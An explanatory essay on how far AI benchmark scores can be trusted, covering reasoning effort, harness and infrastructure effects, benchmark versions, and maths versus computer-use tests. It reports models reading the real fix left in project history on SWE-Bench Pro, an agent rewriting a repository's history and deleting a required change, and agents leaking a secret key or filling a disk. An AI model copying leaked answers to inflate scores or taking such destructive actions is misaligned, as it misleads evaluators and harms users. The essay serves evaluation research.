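More reasoning effort usually raises a model's total score, but it doesn't improve the result on every task. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks, changing the effort level and keeping the tasks, prompts and harness the same. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent carries out technical tasks by typing commands, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at "high" effort and 73 at "extra high". At the higher setting it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before.

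That drop may well be luck. Each task ran only once per effort level, and if 13 tasks change their result at random, a split at least as uneven as eight to five happens 58% of the time. Sun and colleagues ran four attempts per task on another benchmark and found that reversals like these were about as common as expected by chance. The extra effort probably didn't make Sol worse, but it didn't visibly help.

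In a few cases, the record of a run shows how extra work led to a failure. For example, the model GLM-5.2 passed a task to clean up a code repository when it ran at a lower effort. At maximum effort it did more checking, but it failed because it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a change that the marking program required.

Higher effort also made models look for the answer more often. The original SWE-Bench Pro left each project's history, including the real fix, on the test machine. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, and all eight models scored lower at their top effort level. Some of the score gain from higher effort on the original benchmark therefore came from finding the real fix.

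The cost of effort is much more predictable. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. But switching reasoning off doesn't always save money. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, cost more than four times as much with no reasoning as it did at low effort, and made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4.

Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest reasoning effort and raising it only after a check shows that the attempt failed. This matched or beat the highest setting in all their experiments. But like pass@k, it helps only where something, such as good tests for code, can check the result.

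The size of the effect of extra reasoning effort depends on the benchmark. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), raising effort from high to extra high added 0.6 points on the computer-aided design test CADBench, 1.1 points on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, and 7 points on the circuit design benchmark EEBench.

### Output limits

An output limit can make a capable model appear unable to answer. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) limited replies to 256 tokens for the models they accessed over the internet. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons privately before it answers, and that reasoning counts towards the limit. On trial questions, it repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering. Replies with no recognizable answer were marked wrong, so Gemini would have lost marks for the length of its reasoning.

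Şenol and colleagues noticed the problem and raised Gemini's limit to 1,024 tokens. Its replies then used between 200 and 430 tokens, and it answered 67.4% of the questions correctly. They could easily have missed the problem, because a spreadsheet of marks looks the same whether a model answered wrongly or was cut off before it could answer.

On long tasks, the harness determines what happens when a model's reply reaches the length limit. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, on 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In Claude Code, 52 attempts reached the limit, and the harness prompted the model to continue. OpenCode, an open-source harness, doesn't do this. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, 33 of them failed, and the model's overall score was 8 to 9 points lower than in the other harnesses. With a higher limit, the model solved 99 of the 146 affected tasks in OpenCode,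 up from 86. This is consistent with the limit having lowered the score, although a gain of this size could still be chance (p = 0.076).

### Temperature and prompt wording

Prompt wording and temperature now seem to matter little on simple tests. In an essay on benchmarking, Epoch AI compared four software packages that run GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Each package uses a different prompt, and the default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. With only 198 questions, each score has a margin of error of several points, so these results don't rule out a small effect.

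Epoch AI adds that prompts mattered more for older models and can still matter a lot for agents. Rewording had larger effects in the Princeton tests, but those tests reworded the questions themselves, while Epoch AI changed only the instructions around them.

An agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task, even with the temperature set to zero. At that setting, the model always picks its most likely next word, but tiny rounding differences between servers can change which word that is, and one different word early in a task can lead the agent to take different steps. Liu and Han cite a study that ran unchanged set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Each set-up's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6 points, and a good deal of variation remained at temperature zero.

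### Provider faults

Many companies can host the same open model, and some do it badly. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers. Some providers refused requests because of heavy traffic. Others returned empty or unfinished replies, or enforced a lower output limit than they advertised. When Epoch AI used the routing service OpenRouter to reach gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock, the reasoning effort setting didn't reach the model, which performed equally well at low, medium and high. Faults were more common with newer models, which people most want to see tested.

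Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. It did this to measure the providers. It normally fixes such errors before publishing a score, but a less careful tester might leave them in.

The type of API can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its Responses API, and MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own API and the standard one. Both companies have an interest in promoting their own APIs, but an effect is plausible because a generic API may support only some of a model's features.

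### Memory and time limits

The size of the computer on which an agent writes and runs programs affects its score. Anthropic discovered this when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 results didn't match the official leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in its computing cluster. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* explained the cause in February 2026.

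Each Terminal-Bench task runs in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own share of memory and processing power. The benchmark recommends how much of each a task should get. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but shut the container down the moment it used more. The service behind the official leaderboard allowed short bursts above the recommendation. To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

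| Limit on memory and processing power | Tasks lost to infrastructure faults | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra memory, up to three times the recommended amount, prevented crashes but hardly raised the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above three times, faults fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the agent was now solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data-science software. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from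 scratch and need far less memory. The memory limit can therefore favour one model over another.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.5 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads under 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the computing set-ups match. It also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, but didn't measure this.

Scores also depend on how a benchmark marks an agent that has finished the work but is still running at the time limit. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and marked whatever code existed at the deadline. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of 642 tasks, but its code passed on 65 of those 78. It scored 94.9%, but would have scored about 85% if every timeout had counted as a failure. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, used a 20-minute limit and found a working fix in 22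 of the 81 runs that reached it. For someone who wants working code, those runs are successes, but an agent that doesn't know when to stop still wastes its user's time and money.

Benchmark designers have started to keep resource limits from affecting scores. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to reset its limits in version 4.0, first running tasks with plenty of spare capacity and then choosing limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

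### Different versions under one name

Grok 4.6, which xAI released on 12 August 2026, scored 88.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and 26.0% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, according to its model card. A reader who saw both scores labelled only "Terminal-Bench" might think that one was a mistake or that the model had got much worse.

The two scores come from different testers, so some of the gap could be due to the protocol. But Terminal-Bench's own results for six other models show similar drops:

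| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

Version 3.0 has 74 new, harder tasks from a wider range of work. Its designers wrote it because the older version was becoming saturated. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0. Grok 4.5 dropped from second to fourth.

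A small change in a benchmark's version number can come with a large change in scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. They released the corrected tasks as version 2.1, and the scores of the 19 agents they tested rose by up to 12 points, although the ranking barely changed. Terminal-Bench has since adopted a clearer rule that the first number goes up whenever old runs are no longer comparable with new ones.

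Companies' launch tables often mix results from different set-ups. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the tables from four releases in early September. Anthropic and Google listed Claude Opus 5 at 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, while Meta listed it at 68.3%. On AutomationBench, Anthropic listed the same model at 26.9% and Meta listed it at 50.3%. Marie points out that a company can tune the set-up for its own new model and then compare the result with a rival's old or low-effort score.

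Developers' comparisons don't always favor their own models. xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) states that xAI used the best self-reported or public score for each competitor, and it compares Grok at high effort with rivals at maximum effort. These choices favor the rivals, but the comparison still isn't a controlled experiment.

### The same model in different coding harnesses

Estimates of how much the coding harness affects scores vary. Epoch AI reports that changing it moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, and considers it the most important part of the set-up. Four studies from 2026 kept the model fixed, changed the harness and mostly found smaller differences. They are *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, and studies by Arjmandi, by Dan and colleagues, and by Liu and Han.

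| Study | What it compared | Difference in success rate | Difference in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 2 models in 3 harnesses, 50 tasks | 0 to 8 points | About 40 times as many tokens per solved task |
| Arjmandi | 2 models in 2 harnesses each, 80 tasks | 1.25 points for each model, in opposite directions | 1.2 to 1.6 times per solved task |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 models in 3 harnesses, 642 tasks | 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points | Almost none for one model, twice the tokens for another |
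| Liu and Han | 7 models in 3 harnesses, 45 to 445 tasks | Mostly under 5 points on the larger set, with exceptions of up to 14 on the smaller | From under 10% to 4 times |

Liu and Han also repeated runs with nothing changed, which makes their study the most informative. On their 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of the results from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching to another harness also changed 13%, and switching to another model changed 26%. They found no sign that any harness was reliably better than the others on a particular set of tasks.

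The choice of harness did matter in some cases, but the effect depended on the model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, where replies kept reaching the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, it scored 14 points higher than the simplest harness. So a company can't assume that a harness that works well with one model will suit another.

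Arjmandi's averages hide a similar pattern. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's own harness did 9 points worse than a neutral one on 61 tasks from private software projects, but 24 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. These differences nearly cancel out in the average. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so another study needs to confirm it. The averages are also imprecise. For Opus, the plausible range runs from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better with Anthropic's harness, so the study can't rule out a difference big enough to matter to a customer.

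These results are compatible with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI quotes the largest differences it saw, and the newer studies found some almost as large, along with many small ones. Some earlier comparisons may also have measured how well each harness was connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han describe a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. The harnesses in their own study were finished products that can all support an agent through a long programming task.

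The effects on cost are often larger, but they are hard to measure. Vats and Golev measured the fortyfold difference in tokens, many of which are repeated text from earlier steps. Providers charge much less for repeated text, so the difference in money is probably smaller. Arjmandi corrected the cost results in the first version of the study because the software had misread how different companies count repeated text. Even in the corrected version, it is unclear which harness was cheaper with Opus 4.8, because records for 58 runs are missing.

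### Self-reported and independent scores

Companies choose their own test protocols, so they could pick ones that raise their models' scores. Epoch AI took eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025, each from a different developer, and compared their published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own. On that benchmark, at least, companies don't seem to have gained much from choosing the protocol.

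| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% |

None of the differences from Epoch AI's scores is statistically significant. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that the company had endorsed. Six of the other seven companies reported slightly higher scores than Epoch AI found, and the average gap was 1.1 points. That could be due to chance or a slight advantage from the companies' own settings.

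This is good evidence against large-scale exaggeration on GPQA Diamond, although the margin of error was 2 to 3 points for each model, so the comparison could have missed a few points of inflation. It is weaker evidence about agent benchmarks, because GPQA Diamond involves no tools, containers or long histories, and companies can adjust much less of its protocol.

### When a difference belongs to the model

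A higher score is good evidence of a better model if both models were tested on the same version of the benchmark under the same protocol, and if the gap is larger than reruns would produce. The gap needs to be larger when the benchmark has fewer tasks. Liu and Han estimate that running two set-ups once each on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of 5 points four times in five.

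Fable 5's 12.7-point lead over Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 meets these conditions fairly well, because both models ran in Claude Code on the same tasks, with several attempts at most of them. The September launch scores on DeepSWE, 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, do not meet them. Each company announced its own model's score, and the 1.3-point gap is smaller than the usual difference between two runs of the same agent.

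Running two models in the same harness isn't always enough for a fair comparison, because the harness may suit one model better than the other. If the lead holds up in a second harness, or with each model in the harness its developer recommends, the evidence that the leading model is better is much stronger. A customer who will use only one harness can compare the models in that harness and doesn't need to separate the model's effect from the harness's.

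Most protocol problems, apart from access to the answers, lower the score. Unfinished replies, closed containers and refused requests count as wrong answers. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do the work if the tester hasn't checked for these problems. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with room for only about 20,000 tokens of history. The model solved 43 tasks with the ordinary harness, which kept the full conversation, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool results and stepped in if the agent got stuck. The same changes raised the scores of three other models without being adjusted for each one.

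## What does a mathematics score say about computer use?

A high mathematics score is some evidence that a model will use a computer better than a lower-scoring model would, but much weaker evidence of how often it will finish a particular computer task. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but the tests' tasks and marking differ too much for the percentages to be compared directly.

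### What the two tests ask

A FrontierMath problem is a self-contained question with one exact answer. In one sample that Epoch AI published before it created Tier 4, the model must find a polynomial of degree 19 that meets several conditions and calculate its value at 19. The answer is a 25-digit number, which a model can't guess and a program can mark instantly. Tier 4 problems have the same form but use harder mathematics. The model reads the whole problem at the start, can run calculations as it works, and submits an answer when it is ready.

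OSWorld 2.0 tasks start with much less information. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes one in which the user, played by another language model, simply asks the agent to submit a reimbursement claim. The agent has to follow a guide in a PDF, work out the amount from messy receipts, and match it to emails and bank records. It also needs employee details that appear only in an earlier report. While it works, a new email can arrive that changes what it should claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user before submitting.

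The agent controls the computer with mouse and keyboard actions or with code. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. Programs do most of the marking, but a language model decides 11.5% of the marks, on questions such as whether an email suits its context.

| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A complete problem in text | Screenshots, plus files, emails and records that the agent has to find |
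| Feedback | The results of the model's own calculations | A new picture after each action, often with no sign that anything is wrong |
| Goal | One exact answer | A broad request, with some requirements hidden or arriving later |
| Cost of a wrong action | Wasted time | Wasted time, or damage to files, accounts and messages |
| Retrying | The model can start again at any point before it submits | The agent has to continue from whatever it has already changed |

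An agent's mistakes on a computer can have harmful side effects, which are easy to overlook and have no equivalent on a mathematician's scratch paper. XLANG Lab checked some tasks for such effects and described an agent that uploaded a software project as asked but published a secret access key with it. Another agent saw that the computer had 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk.

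Agents also spent little effort correcting mistakes. In XLANG Lab's analysis, recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of each model's activity. More often, agents lost track of a requirement, missed a message that arrived midway, or guessed when they should have asked. Such errors matter more on long tasks, where one uncorrected mistake can ruin hours of work. Agents also have to read the screen correctly, and errors in visual perception accounted for most wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's benchmark of easy questions.

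### Results on OSWorld 2.0

In OpenAI's simulation of working speed, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored lower, at 65.7%. Both are partial scores. OpenAI did not publish the binary score, the share of tasks that Astra completed in full, but Steel.dev lists both scores for several other systems:

| System | Partial score | Binary score | Tester |
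|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular's agent | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab |

The three systems with partial scores between 66% and 74% completed 28% to 32% of the tasks, so Astra's binary score is probably around 30%. This is only a rough guess, because a system with a higher partial score sometimes completes fewer tasks, as Simular's agent does compared with Muse Spark 1.3.

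More computing is an expensive way to narrow the gap between partial and complete work. In XLANG Lab's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 produced six times as much text as GPT-5.5 but scored only about five points higher on the partial score. Its lead on the binary score was larger, at 20.6% to 13.0%, but it cost about $72 per task, compared with $26 for GPT-5.5.

Models also do worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any that would take more than 163 minutes. Newer models have better overall scores, but a company should still find out how long its own tasks are before it applies an average to them.

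The evidence on the newest models is thinner. Steel.dev calculated that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 70.5%, based on OpenAI's statement that it was 2.1 points behind Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the closest result is on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. This is encouraging but indirect evidence about computer use, since graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the benchmark's public tasks, according to XLANG Lab.

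### Subtracting the percentages

A percentage score depends on how hard the test is, and these two tests were not designed to be equally hard. The 25-point gap between Astra's 97.6 in mathematics and its 72.6 in computer use therefore doesn't measure how much worse it is at using a computer.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in the corrected version of the original OSWorld but only 20.6% of those in OSWorld 2.0, though its skill with computers was the same in both. By August 2026 the original was close to saturation, with Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent at 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Mathematics scores are just as sensitive to the choice of problems. Astra solved 98% of Tier 4 but only 3% of the open conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. If FrontierMath Erdős replaced Tier 4, the same subtraction would put Astra's computer-use score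 about 70 points above its mathematics score.

The gap between the two scores also depends on how the tests are marked. A Tier 4 answer is either right or wrong, while an unfinished OSWorld task can earn most of its marks. If Astra fully completes about 30% of OSWorld tasks, giving no partial credit would widen the gap from 25 points to nearly 70.

### Criticism of OSWorld

Computer-use benchmarks wrongly mark some of an agent's runs as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The study found that 15.3% of the failures were wrongly marked, with a plausible range of 10% to 22%.

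Ten of the 57 runs from the original OSWorld (17.5%) were marked wrongly. In eight of them, the agent had done the task in an acceptable way that the marking program didn't recognize. The other two involved broken tasks, one of which required the agent to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they can't estimate how often the benchmark passed work it should have failed, and their result doesn't prove that OSWorld scores are too low overall. It does show why the last few points on a nearly saturated test are hard to interpret. If five tasks in every hundred are impossible, they account for one in twelve failures for an agent that scores 40%, but half the failures for an agent that scores 90%.

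OSWorld 2.0 went through more checking. Two people independently completed each task, and XLANG Lab ran several leading agents to look for cases where the marking program passed wrong results or failed correct ones. In one example it gives, a task asks for the shortest walking route but the marking program checks only the stops, so an agent could get credit for a driving route. Dong and colleagues' audit didn't cover the new version, so there is no comparable outside estimate of how many faults remain.

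A correctly graded task can still be a poor match for real work. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own experience, while interviews with practitioners contributed only a few. The websites are copies hosted by XLANG Lab, which makes the test repeatable but removes the changing layouts and bot blocking that an agent meets on the live web.

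It also isn't entirely clear which skill the score measures. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, files and direct connections to software, and much less into operating programs through the screen. That approach is sensible where it is possible, but a company whose old expenses system can only be used by clicking through forms might get worse results than the score implies.

### Verifiers and repeated attempts

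Mathematics has another advantage that neither score captures. A verifier is a procedure that can tell a correct output from a wrong one, and a good verifier can turn a model that rarely succeeds into a dependable source of correct answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is 99.4%. A perfect verifier would reject every wrong answer, so the user would never see one. The model would need 20 attempts on average to produce a correct answer.

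Proof checkers come close to this ideal. Formalizing a proof means writing out every step in a language that a proof checker can verify. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A checker would accept the proof only once every step followed from the ones before, however many faulty steps the model wrote along the way. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem, but that takes far less work than checking the whole proof.

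The 99.4% depends on both assumptions. If a model always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the others, its average success rate is also 5%, but a hundred attempts at each problem will gain nothing. The verifier also has to be very good, because a model that usually fails gives it many wrong answers to let through. If every right answer passes and each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, the results are:

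| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% |
| 1 in 20 | 51% |

A verifier that catches 95% of wrong answers sounds strict, yet almost half of what it accepts here would be wrong.

Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath without the help of a verifier. A model taking the test submits one answer and doesn't see the answer key. The verifier is useful when a mathematician uses the model on an unsolved problem and can let it fail many times.

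Most computer tasks have no such verifier. To check an expense claim, a program would need information about which receipts belong to the trip, which costs the company covers, and which project to charge. With that information, it could fill in the form itself. OSWorld 2.0 can grade its expense-claim task automatically only because it uses receipts created for the task and an answer decided in advance.

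Some computer tasks have partial checks. Software developers can run tests, and an expenses system can reject a claim whose total doesn't match the bank statement. But a claim with the right total can still be charged to the wrong project.

Retrying is also harder. An agent that submits the same claim a hundred times may get it paid more than once, and no one can take back an email that a customer has read. A company can avoid some of these problems by letting the agent work on a copy of the system, or prepare drafts for a clerk to approve. The clerk then becomes the verifier. This could save a lot of time if the agent succeeds 90% of the time, but at 5% the clerk would reject an average of 19 drafts for every good one and would be better off doing the job alone.

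### Do scores rise and fall together?

A mathematics score may still be useful evidence of how well a model can use a computer, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. If one underlying ability drives most scores, mathematics and computer-use tests both partly measure that ability.

Statisticians look for such a common factor by checking how much of the variation in many scores a single number per model can account for. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applies this method to standard benchmark results for dozens of open models. One number per model accounted for about 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%.

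The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar idea to current models. Epoch AI combines results from 59 benchmarks, including FrontierMath, OSWorld 2.0 and a set of chess puzzles, and gives scores for 264 models. No model has taken every test, so the index can't just average the results. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the results together. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to be included.

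Epoch AI adjusts some scores before it fits the curve. On a multiple-choice test, it counts the score a model would get by guessing as zero. On the old version of FrontierMath Tier 4, where it found errors in 40% of the problems, it counts the highest score a model could properly earn as 100%. When a model has several results on one benchmark, such as results at different effort levels, Epoch AI uses the highest. The index therefore measures capability, and a model's weaker results under other settings don't lower its index score.

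The formula helps to explain what a common factor can and can't predict. Here are two imaginary models with capabilities of 150 and 160, taking two imaginary tests, with a set at 0.1 for both:

| | Easier test (D = 140) | Harder test (D = 165) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with C = 150 | 73% | 18% |
| Model with C = 160 | 88% | 38% |

The stronger model scores higher on both tests, so a customer who saw only the first column could correctly guess which model would do better on the second. To predict that model's score of 38%, the customer would need to know how hard the second test is.

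A company's expense claims are like the second test. Nobody has measured how difficult they are for AI models, and the only way to find out is to have models process them. Epoch AI warns that its benchmark results may not carry over to other contexts and uses.

Near-perfect scores are also a poor guide to a model's place on the index, because the curve is nearly flat at the top. Under the formula, going from 39 to 40 correct answers out of 41 on Tier 4 implies the same rise in capability as going from 50% to 67%. A single lucky or unlucky answer could make a model like Astra look much stronger or weaker than it is.

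The common factor is least useful for choosing between models that are close in ability. Height predicts basketball ability quite well in the general population but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Similarly, FrontierMath scores easily distinguish Astra from a 2024 model, but differences between the leading models often depend on the subject. In OpenAI's tables, Claude Opus 5 trails GPT-5.6 Sol 73.2% to 83.0% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but leads it 70.2% to 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0.

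The mathematics gap is four problems, so it could be luck. But when Snorkel AI tested both models on OSWorld 2.0 itself, it also found Opus 5 ahead of Sol, on both the partial and the binary score. A customer who chose between the models by their mathematics scores would probably have picked the weaker one for computer use.

A higher mathematics score doesn't guarantee a higher composite score. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra five points below Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index, although Astra has the higher FrontierMath score.

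### Rankings and absolute scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He considers them badly flawed but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. Much of his explanation is that benchmarks can rank models correctly even when the scores themselves mean little.

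The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a test of recognizing objects in photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. Scores on the old test were therefore a good way to pick the best model, but they badly understated the error rate on new photographs, even though the task was the same.

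Rankings of language models are less stable. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found that the rankings often differed from one benchmark to another. They suspected that some models had been trained more for certain kinds of test. When they gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it, the rankings agreed much more closely, and a single factor explained nearly all of the variation in scores.

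This supports the idea of a common factor, but it describes the models' potential after equal preparation. A company that buys access to Astra or Fable gets whatever preparation the developer chose. The developer may have trained the model heavily on spreadsheets and not at all on old expenses systems, so the models can rank differently on the company's tasks than on a leaderboard.

### Does mathematics training improve other skills?

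Even a strong correlation between mathematics and computer-use scores wouldn't show that learning mathematics makes a model better at using computers. Developers usually give a new model more computing power, more data and practice on many kinds of task, so both scores could rise without one skill helping the other. To find out whether skills transfer, researchers have to train a model on mathematics alone and test it on something else.

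In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Reasoning?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 open models already trained to reason. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics showed little of that gain in other areas, including science questions, programming, planning and following instructions.

They then trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics problems, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and gets a reward when the answer is right. The versions trained by reinforcement learning also improved outside mathematics, while those trained by imitation often got worse at general tasks. Imitation changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, which may be why the model lost other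 skills.

Mathematics training can therefore help with other tasks, but whether it does depends on the training method and the task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to six kinds of problem. Models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in the text they first learn from, when trained on other subjects. To improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they needed training on those specific problems. Office work involves a lot of tables, but also screens, emails and unclear instructions, which neither study tested.

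Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 14.6 points on Tier 4 and by 6.9 on OSWorld 2.0, but OpenAI also trained it specifically for professional environments. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement in computer use came from that training and how much, if any, came from better mathematics.

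## What do test scores say about professional decisions?

A high test score is good evidence that a model has much of the knowledge a professional needs, but weak evidence of how well its decisions would turn out at work. In a large medical trial, language models named a relevant illness in about 95% of written cases, but members of the public who consulted those models named one in about a third. In a study of software projects, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests.

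### What a decision adds to a question

An exam question normally supplies every fact needed to answer it. A medical exam might describe a student with a sudden headache, a fever and a stiff neck, and ask for the diagnosis. A real patient may mention only the headache. The doctor has to decide what else to ask about, because there isn't time to ask about everything. A model could know meningitis thoroughly and still miss a case because the patient didn't mention a stiff neck and the model didn't ask.

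Most exams also count every wrong answer the same. In practice, sending home a patient with a brain bleed can kill them, while sending one with a tension headache to hospital wastes an afternoon. A doctor who isn't sure can order a scan or call a specialist. Few tests give credit for that, so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that asks for help.

Someone also has to answer for a professional decision. A doctor can lose their licence over a negligent decision. Because a model holds no licence, the responsibility for its mistakes falls on whoever uses it, as it did on Air Canada when its chatbot described the airline's refund policy incorrectly.

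Exams are fairly good at predicting how well people will do a job. A law graduate who does well in the bar exam is likely to make a competent lawyer, as the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) points out. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the essay goes too far when it argues that a model's result measures only its performance on the test itself. But the law graduate has also had years of practice dealing with people, and a model's bar exam score is no evidence that it can advise a nervous client.

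### Two systems that are both 95% accurate

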